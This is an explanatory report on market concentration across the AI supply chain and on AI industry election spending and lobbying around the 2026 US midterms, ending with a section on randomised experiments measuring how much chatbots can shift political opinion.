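Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market range from about 70 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, 2026) to 83 per cent by value (Stead and Hobbs). The estimates may differ partly because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, and analysts must decide whether to count those chips as part of the market.

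Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about double the year before, with 93 per cent of it from data centres. The gross margin was 74.8 per cent, which means that Nvidia sold its products for about four times what they cost to produce. Gross margin leaves out research, a large expense for a chip designer, but Nvidia still made $65.3 billion in profit after paying for it, a share of revenue that companies with close competitors rarely reach.

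Four or five very rich customers brought in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The biggest buyers now design their own chips. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that shipments of custom chips would grow by 44.6 per cent in 2026, compared with 16.1 per cent for processors like Nvidia's that anyone can buy. Servers built on custom chips would then make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments. Google has gone furthest, and has begun supplying its chips to other companies' data centres, as IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) describes. Nvidia therefore has to compete with Google for outside customers as well as for Google's own orders.

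Custom AI chips do not make manufacturing more diverse, because TSMC makes them too. TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the market in the second quarter, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all contract chip manufacturing, including old designs for household electronics, so it understates TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, which is around 90 per cent. Demand for AI servers kept TSMC's advanced production lines full that quarter. Its gross margin was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, so Nvidia and its main supplier both earn far more than their production costs.

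One step further back there is no competition at all. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for making chips.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market with one dominant company scores higher than a market with three equal leaders, even if the top three have the same combined share in both. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

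TSMC's 72.5 per cent share of contract chip manufacturing contributes 5,256 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' market shares. The next four companies are Samsung with 5.9 per cent, China's SMIC with 5.4, UMC with 3.9 and GlobalFoundries with 3.2, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Together they add only 89 points, bringing the total to about 5,350, compared with 5,000 for a market split equally between two companies. Chip design scores nearly as high. Even if Nvidia's share is only 70 per cent, it alone contributes 4,900 points.

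*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to estimates by the market research firm Synergy Research Group.

| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Points, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 16 |
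| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | not listed | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | not listed | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others | not listed | about 1% each | 12 |

The points add up to 1,358. The companies in the remaining tenth of the market are too small to add more than about 10, although rounding in the published shares could move the total by several dozen. The total is well below the American threshold and about the same as for a market of seven equal companies.

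The index also shows a change that combined market share does not. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in 2025. In 2026 it was back at 61 per cent, after three years of strong growth. But the three companies' contribution to the index fell from 1,410 points in 2025 to 1,293 in 2026, because Google gained on the leader and the three became more alike in size.

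An HHI depends on how the market is defined, and the cloud market as a whole is a poor fit for AI. AI-specific services make up about a third of cloud spending, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). A developer that needs a hundred thousand new chips in one place has fewer providers to choose from than a shop that wants to host its website, so the AI part of the market could be more concentrated than the whole.

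It has also been the easiest part to enter. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, went from almost nothing to the top ten cloud providers in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge, which would raise the index again.

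### Who owns the computing power and who uses it

Compute has become more concentrated than cloud revenue. Epoch AI calculates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the unit Epoch uses to compare different hardware. Chips Google designed itself accounted for almost 4 million of that.

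These figures are estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports. The confidence intervals for chip sales mostly span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The conversion to H100s relies on each chip's advertised speed, which real workloads may not reach. Such errors are too small to explain the gap between the five companies and everyone else, but the ranking within the five is less certain.

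Most developers of frontier models rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use separately from ownership. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the largest user. The largest of the five used less than three times as much as the smallest, a modest difference given that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years.

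The five leading developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents. If Google's 5 million were a quarter of the world's total, the total was about 20 million, and the five developers used less than a third of it. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. The remaining compute runs advertising and recommendation systems, search features and the workloads of other cloud customers.

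Companies that own computing power have an advantage over those that rent it. Google owned about three times as much computing power as Google DeepMind was using, and could in principle move some of it from paying customers to its own researchers. OpenAI would have to find a supplier willing to rent it more. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Investment in AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, and only companies with very large profits or very patient investors can take part at that level.

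Companies that rent computing power have reduced their dependence on any single owner. In practice, Microsoft no longer has the exclusive right to supply OpenAI, which now also gets much of its computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relies on both Amazon and Google, and has started to rent from SpaceX, whose models compete with Anthropic's.

### How long leads in frontier models last

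The clearest evidence against lasting dominance comes from the models themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis in late November 2026 with 65 points. The best Chinese model scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models between the two. An unhappy Anthropic customer therefore had at least three close substitutes from American companies alone.

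Leaders have also lost market share quickly. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent and Google's from 7 to 21 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its exact figures deserve some suspicion, but they show how the HHI can miss a change of leader. The three companies contributed about 2,700 points to the index in 2023 and 2,800 in 2025, which would suggest a highly concentrated and stable market, even though OpenAI had lost almost half of its share.

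In the consumer market, OpenAI has around a billion users, and Google's Gemini app reached the same number in October 2026. These counts don't translate into market shares, because the same person can use both.

Business customers often use several companies' models. Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. They found frequent turnover among the most popular models, and no model that dominated every kind of task. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar ability. Because developers use OpenRouter to switch between models, turnover there probably exaggerates how easily an ordinary company changes supplier.

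The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This shows that developers can't keep charging a high price for last year's abilities. It is weaker evidence about the newest models, for which a developer with a real lead may still be able to charge a premium. Some of the fall also came from better chips and software rather than from competition.

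Open-weight models limit that premium. In September 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that they were three to six months behind the frontier. Smaller models have also become competitive with one another. Inkling 2 Mini, an American model from Thinking Machines Lab that runs on a personal computer, scored 20 points on the Intelligence Index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B.

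Companies may not keep releasing free models at this rate. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 only as a paid service, and by late November Google had not added to its open Gemma series since April.

### The United States, China and everyone else

China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its models than in computing power or revenue. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. That fits Epoch's ownership figures, in which Chinese companies hold just over 5 per cent of the total, a falling share and less than any one of the largest American owners. Epoch leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, so Chinese companies use more than the figures show, but Epoch doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

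China's six leading AI companies together bring in about 10 per cent as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because most of them give their best models away. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Low revenue matters less for Alibaba or ByteDance, which can pay for AI out of their other businesses, than for a start-up like Zhipu.

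Nvidia has lost its dominance in China, where its share of the AI chip market fell below 60 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei has overtaken it as the main source of new AI computing power there, at least by advertised speed. Export rules and Beijing's support for domestic chips explain much of these changes, so they are weak evidence of how Nvidia would do against Huawei in open competition.

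Everyone else has even less computing power. The five American companies and China hold about three-quarters of the world's total, and some of the rest belongs to other American firms such as SpaceX. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power, meaning a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that does not lead in frontier AI, can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. The two most concentrated stages of the supply chain are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, but even a country that is indispensable to producing AI may have to rent most of the AI it uses.

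### Why estimates of China's lag differ

The usual way to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones is to take a Chinese model's current test score and find when an American model first reached it. 80,000 Hours estimates a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months when it compared Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

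Mozilla's lower figure of three to six months dates from September and covers open-weight models from any developer. Tom's Hardware gave the higher figure of up to nine months in late November. That forecast assumes that American developers will get better at preventing distillation and that Chinese companies will find it harder to rent advanced chips abroad. Zhipu had reportedly already delayed new models because it lacked chips.

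Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China would be about 13 months behind if it relied only on its own computing power, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. Stopping distillation completely would therefore add roughly six and a half months to the present lag. To bring the lag to nine months, American developers would have to remove a little over a third of the benefit of distillation. That doesn't seem far-fetched, but distillation is hard to measure from outside, and several leading Chinese developers deny that they depend on it.

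The gap appears to have widened partly because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index to include tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. An 18-point gap on the new index is therefore not comparable with a gap on the old one, and points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Newer American models had also come out since Epoch made its comparison, which may have widened the gap until the next Chinese release.

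People with a stake in how far behind China is choose estimates that suit their interests. Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell more chips to China, said the country was "nanoseconds behind". David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said it was six to nine months behind and argued that every month counted. Only Sacks's figure is within the range of the measurements.

### What competition authorities have found

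Competition authorities have looked most closely at partnerships in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer and supplies its computing power. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received a share of the developers' equity or revenue and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, so part of the money returned to the investor as sales.

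The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, limit other companies' access to chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The staff didn't conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships as possible mergers and closed every case without deciding whether the partnership harmed competition. In 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell below the legal thresholds for a review. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

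The CMA's separate investigation of the cloud market, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power in Britain, partly because technical obstacles and fees for moving data out kept customers from leaving. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. Yet cloud computing, the layer where an authority has found market power, is the least concentrated by the HHI among those for which Synergy's or TrendForce's figures allow a calculation.

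### Where dominance looks durable

A high market share is only indirect evidence of market power, the ability to set prices or terms. OpenAI had half of the business market for AI in 2023, but its share then fell. Amazon has only about a quarter of the cloud market, yet few of its customers leave. Assessing market power also requires knowing how hard it is for customers to switch, whether new competitors can enter, and how much profit the seller makes.

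On those tests, chip manufacturing is the most securely concentrated layer. TSMC has a record market share and high margins, and even customers rich enough to design their own chips have TSMC make them. A serious rival would need years to build factories and learn to run them, and it would have to buy its most advanced machines from ASML.

Nvidia is still dominant, but it is more exposed to competition because its best customers are becoming its competitors and Google is large enough to sell chips to the others. If a company has to cut prices to keep its customers, its margin usually falls before it loses much of the market. Nvidia's margin was 74.8 per cent in the autumn of 2026, which gave little sign of such pressure. The shortage of AI chips could be hiding the effect, however, because a new competitor can sell all its chips without taking orders from Nvidia when customers buy everything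 that anyone can produce.

The three big cloud companies look likely to keep their position as a group, even though Google has been gaining on Amazon. Frontier models are the most contested layer, with several developers close together at the top and cheap open-weight models a few months behind. But nearly all of these developers buy computing power from companies in the concentrated layers beneath them, so those suppliers can hold a great deal of power even while model developers compete.

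## Records of election spending and lobbying

The companies that dominate the AI supply chain have plenty of money to spend on politics. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are the best-documented test so far of whether that money buys influence, because federal law makes much of the spending public and two groups with AI money spent it on opposite sides.

### Super PACs and undisclosed donors

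A super PAC (political action committee) can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates and parties. It can't donate to a candidate, so it mostly buys its own advertisements. Super PACs emerged after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* and must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Some nonprofits are allowed to spend on politics without naming their donors, which Americans call dark money. A company can give to such a nonprofit, which then gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC's report lists only the nonprofit. According to the Los Angeles Times, the research group OpenSecrets counted over $1 billion of dark money in the 2024 elections, $350 million more than in the previous presidential election.

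### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks by number of candidates, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Together these gifts would make up nearly all of the $76 million that the network's main committee had raised by mid-October. The network had announced commitments of $140 million, nearly twice what the committee had raised.

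Public First started a few months later to oppose it. It wants stronger safeguards and objects to federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal rules to replace them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a linked nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of the money for elections, but the gift may still have freed other donors' money for that purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network, and donors whose names are not public gave millions more.

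OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that the networks are independent of them. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, and their advertisements seldom mention AI. One advertisement praised a Utah congresswoman by quoting President Trump, and another praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Sledge explained the tactic to The Intercept (2026), saying that voters don't like AI much but that a politician who wins with the industry's help will remember who paid. Winning with advertisements about other issues gives a politician no mandate on AI policy.

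Other companies concentrated on the states. Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google also backed another for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

### Spending and results

NDTV Profit, which carried a Bloomberg report, published these totals within days of the election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
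|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

The two spending figures add up to $117 million, but Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found only $79 million of spending by AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker counts spending that super PACs report to the FEC for advertising and similar activities in federal races. The networks' own totals probably include other spending, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida and the $3 million that Public First transferred to another committee that supported a Californian candidate.

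Spending totals count the same dollars twice if they include both transfers between committees and the advertisements those transfers later paid for. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* notes that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million by 14 October, of which $47 million went to other committees and none went directly to advertisements. The committee still had $23.8 million on that date, and the network finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

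Some of the money is harder to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A campaign-finance watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

Both networks spent mainly on primaries, the elections in which each party chooses its candidate. By late October, they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to general-election races that either party might have won.

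These sums are large for a single industry by American standards, but not for the election as a whole. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC FORM 3X* (2026), the pro-Trump super PAC's post-election report, shows that it paid out $471 million during the year. AI donors also gave to such groups, so the two networks' budgets understate what people in the industry spent on the election.

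### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks mostly avoided each other, except in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and promptly report safety incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025.

Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements attacked him over support he had received from technology billionaires, including the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, and contained little criticism of the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf and presented the act as the reason to vote for him. Fortune (2026) puts total spending by pro-safety groups at $19 million, including spending by super PACs outside the network. One of these groups, Dream NYC, got most of its money from an employee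 of Anthropic and an employee of OpenAI.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who took 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher then promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation.

Leading the Future could claim that it had beaten the sponsor of a law it disliked, and other lawmakers may have noticed that sponsoring such a law can draw a campaign against them. But it did not get a representative who agreed with it. The campaign may also have helped Bores for a while. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, written the day before the vote, Piper (2026) wrote that he had gained support after the attacks began. Attention alone could have caused the rise, and there is no way to know whether he would have won without the advertisements.

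The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations from two of its funders. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the network had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again.

### The South Carolina Senate race

In the general election, the industry spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than it spent on any other candidate in a competitive race. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote.

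News reports disagree about how much the industry spent on her:

- Over $2 million, in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, is the amount from American Mission alone, Leading the Future's Republican arm.
- $4.8 million, in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, combines American Mission with Building the Future, a newer super PAC linked to the same network.
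- Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, credit the whole $4.8 million to Building the Future "through two campaign arms", which is probably the same total under one name.
- Over $4.1 million, in NDTV Profit's report, may come from an earlier cut-off date.

The best reading is $4.8 million from the two super PACs together, with less than $2.8 million of it from Building the Future.

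If Andrews won nearly all the other votes, the state moved about 25 points towards the Democrats in two years. A few million dollars of advertising was unlikely to stop a swing of that size. So Graham's defeat doesn't show that the money had no effect, since she might have lost by more without it.

### What voters thought about AI

Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Exit polling also found that 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The second result is harder to interpret, because people who tell a pollster that one issue matters may say the same about several others, and because the question combined AI with data centres. Someone angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on safety tests for frontier models.

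Local votes point the same way, with voters opposing data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, so they are weaker evidence of national opinion than the total suggests.

Public hostility to AI limits the influence of political spending. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear pro-AI spending. But he works for a progressive advocacy group, and voters' strong opinions on election day may fade by the time Congress negotiates the details of a bill two years later.

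### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future won 41 of its 46 decided races, or 89 per cent. It could have done as well without changing any votes, by backing candidates who were already likely to win. For example, a group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance can expect about 43 wins out of 48 without buying any advertisements. Public First's lower rate, 10 out of 17, could mean that its money was less effective or that it chose harder races.

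The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, claimed success in about 92 per cent of its races in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its money backed losing candidates.

When both sides spend heavily, the effect of the money is harder to infer from the election result. The more than $8 million spent against Bores and the $15 million spent for him might each have moved thousands of votes and largely cancelled out. The winner's margin could then be the same as if neither side had spent anything.

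The national swing also decided many races. Democrats won 260 seats in the House and took nine Senate seats from the Republicans, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In Ohio, Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans. Brown won in 2026, a good year for Democrats, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

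A winning candidate may also disagree with the donor. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then supported state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

All these problems could make a network look more influential than it is, but win rates also miss influence that happens before anyone votes. If a state legislator reads about the Bores campaign and decides not to introduce a similar bill, the network has succeeded without spending anything in that legislator's district. White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress comes from a similar fear of being targeted. Dahl's critics described this kind of influence when they said that power can keep a question from coming to a vote.

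Donations in safe seats may also be valuable because a few well-placed allies in Congress can block or dilute a bill, which must pass both chambers, usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and has to survive a possible veto. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the networks may have wanted such allies. On this view, donating to a certain winner can be worth the money because it earns goodwill, even though it doesn't change who wins.

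### Designs that could measure influence

The cleanest way to measure advertising's effect on votes would be to advertise in randomly chosen districts or television markets and compare the results with those in the rest. A super PAC could run such an experiment, but one election would not include enough races. To detect a rise in the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 400 comparable races with the money and as many without it. Fairshake had 18 competitive races. Measuring the effect on vote shares would take fewer cases, because a vote share contains more information than a win or a loss.

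Researchers could test whether electing a network's candidates affects policy by comparing districts where its candidate narrowly won with districts where its candidate narrowly lost. Chance decides many very close races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and a difference in how their representatives later voted on AI would be evidence of an effect. The two AI networks together have had too few close races for this, but researchers could combine several elections or add the crypto network's races.

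To measure deterrence, researchers need a record of what lawmakers intended before the threat appeared. They could ask state legislators in confidence which AI bills they planned to introduce, then check whether legislators who faced a well-funded primary dropped more of their planned bills than legislators who did not. Without a survey, they could compare bill sponsorship before and after a super PAC entered a state, using states it had not entered as a control.

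In an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices on behalf of members who had donated to campaigns. About a third of the requests, chosen at random, described the members as donors, and the rest described them only as local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. This is strong evidence that money buys access, though a meeting may not change how a legislator votes.

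### Federal lobbying

Lobbying continues between elections. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22 per cent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

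The sums are small for companies of this size. At the rate it was earning in the autumn, Nvidia alone made $7.5 million in profit about every 15 minutes. The companies could therefore afford to spend many times more on lobbying if they expected a return.

Older industries spend much more. According to OpenSecrets, pharmaceutical and health-product companies have recently spent over $350 million a year on federal lobbying, and oil and gas companies over $100 million. At their third-quarter rate, the three AI companies would spend about $30 million a year. But this compares three companies with whole industries, and it leaves out Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, whose lobbying reports cover AI along with many other subjects.

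Crypto is closer to AI in how it spends on elections. The crypto network Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, more than both AI networks combined, and largely in one direction. The industry also spent heavily in the 2024 election, and in 2025 Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry had sought. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says AI donors are closely following crypto's model. The precedent suggests that such spending can influence legislation, but Trump also wanted the law, and his support could explain its passage at least as well as the industry's money.

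Disclosure reports show how much a company spent on lobbying and which subjects it raised, but not what its lobbyists asked for or whether they got it. The reports also omit much personal contact, because federal law generally requires people to register only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client. A chief executive can therefore lobby the president without registering. Jensen Huang's talks with Trump about chip exports, for example, may have mattered more than all the lobbying Nvidia paid for in the same year.

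European figures are hard to compare with these. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that technology companies spend €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. Their total covers hundreds of companies with many interests besides AI and relies on the companies' self-declared annual estimates.

### Regulatory capture and the industry's case

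Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on how this could happen in American AI policy. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasise some goals too much. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information.

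Most of these channels would barely appear in spending records. A developer that decides which safety results to publish, or funds research that officials later read, may influence a law without reporting any lobbying on it. However, the interviews reflect what experts believed in 2024, before the AI super PACs existed, and interviews with 17 people cannot establish how often capture happens.

The industry has a reasonable case for taking part in politics. Developers know things about their systems that legislators need to know, and a law written without their input could require tests that don't work. Supporters of one national rulebook argue that 50 sets of state rules would burden start-ups more than large companies, which can afford the lawyers. Anthropic said it made its gift because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation, according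 to WYSU (2026).

These arguments justify some activities better than others. Technical knowledge is a good reason to testify at a hearing, but it doesn't explain an advertisement about a candidate's link to Bankman-Fried. Anthropic's argument justifies responding to a rival better than it defends the system, because any company could use it once another had started spending.

The split between the networks also weakens the simplest account of regulatory capture, in which a united industry spends money to prevent regulation. But two factions that disagree about how strict the rules should be can still leave others out of the debate. Both networks favour developing AI, and neither is likely to finance a candidate who wants to stop it. Stricter rules can also benefit a large developer if small competitors find them harder to follow, though that does not prove that a company supports them for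 this reason.

### State laws and attempts to override them

AI money does not seem to reliably produce the policies its donors want, since Leading the Future's backers still do not have the national rulebook they sought. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put similar language into a defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot override state laws as an act of Congress could. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that Trump has since pressed Congress to pass a law overriding them. Congress had not done so by the November elections.

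Meanwhile, states continued to pass AI laws. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress in 2026 with help from Public First.

The industry lobbied against the original bills in both California and New York, and the laws that eventually passed were weaker. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024, after OpenAI, Meta and others had opposed it, and signed the narrower one a year later. New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before she signed it, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. A count of bills passed would miss these changes and record both laws as defeats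 for the industry. It is uncertain whether lobbying caused the changes, because governors also worry about driving employers away and about whether a law will work, but influence looks most plausible in these cases.

The main result at the federal level has been a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press and other news organisations reported. The accord has no legal force, so a company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment but no fine. This gives the signatories more freedom than a binding law with the same requirements would.

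That outcome suits companies that want light regulation, but it is weak evidence that their spending caused it. Trump already opposed strict rules, and donors often give to politicians who agree with them. His administration has also not always done what the companies wanted. In June it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models, and before the midterms the Federal Trade Commission had begun sending civil subpoenas in an investigation of AI companies. Stronger evidence of influence would be an official dropping a planned binding rule after the companies objected, with no other change that could explain the decision.

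## Experiments on political persuasion by AI systems

A company with a popular chatbot already has voters' attention, which a super PAC has to pay for. The company could influence voters directly by making its chatbot favour one party, and a government could do the same by putting pressure on the company. Randomised experiments have measured how far a chatbot that argues for one side can move opinion, but only among people who agreed to talk with it, usually for money. There is much less evidence about what owners have done with the chatbots the public uses.

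### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and models told to present facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. A month after participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

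Hackenburg's team found that the number of checkable claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values worked less well than facts, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring, and they found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Hackenburg's team, however, found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message.

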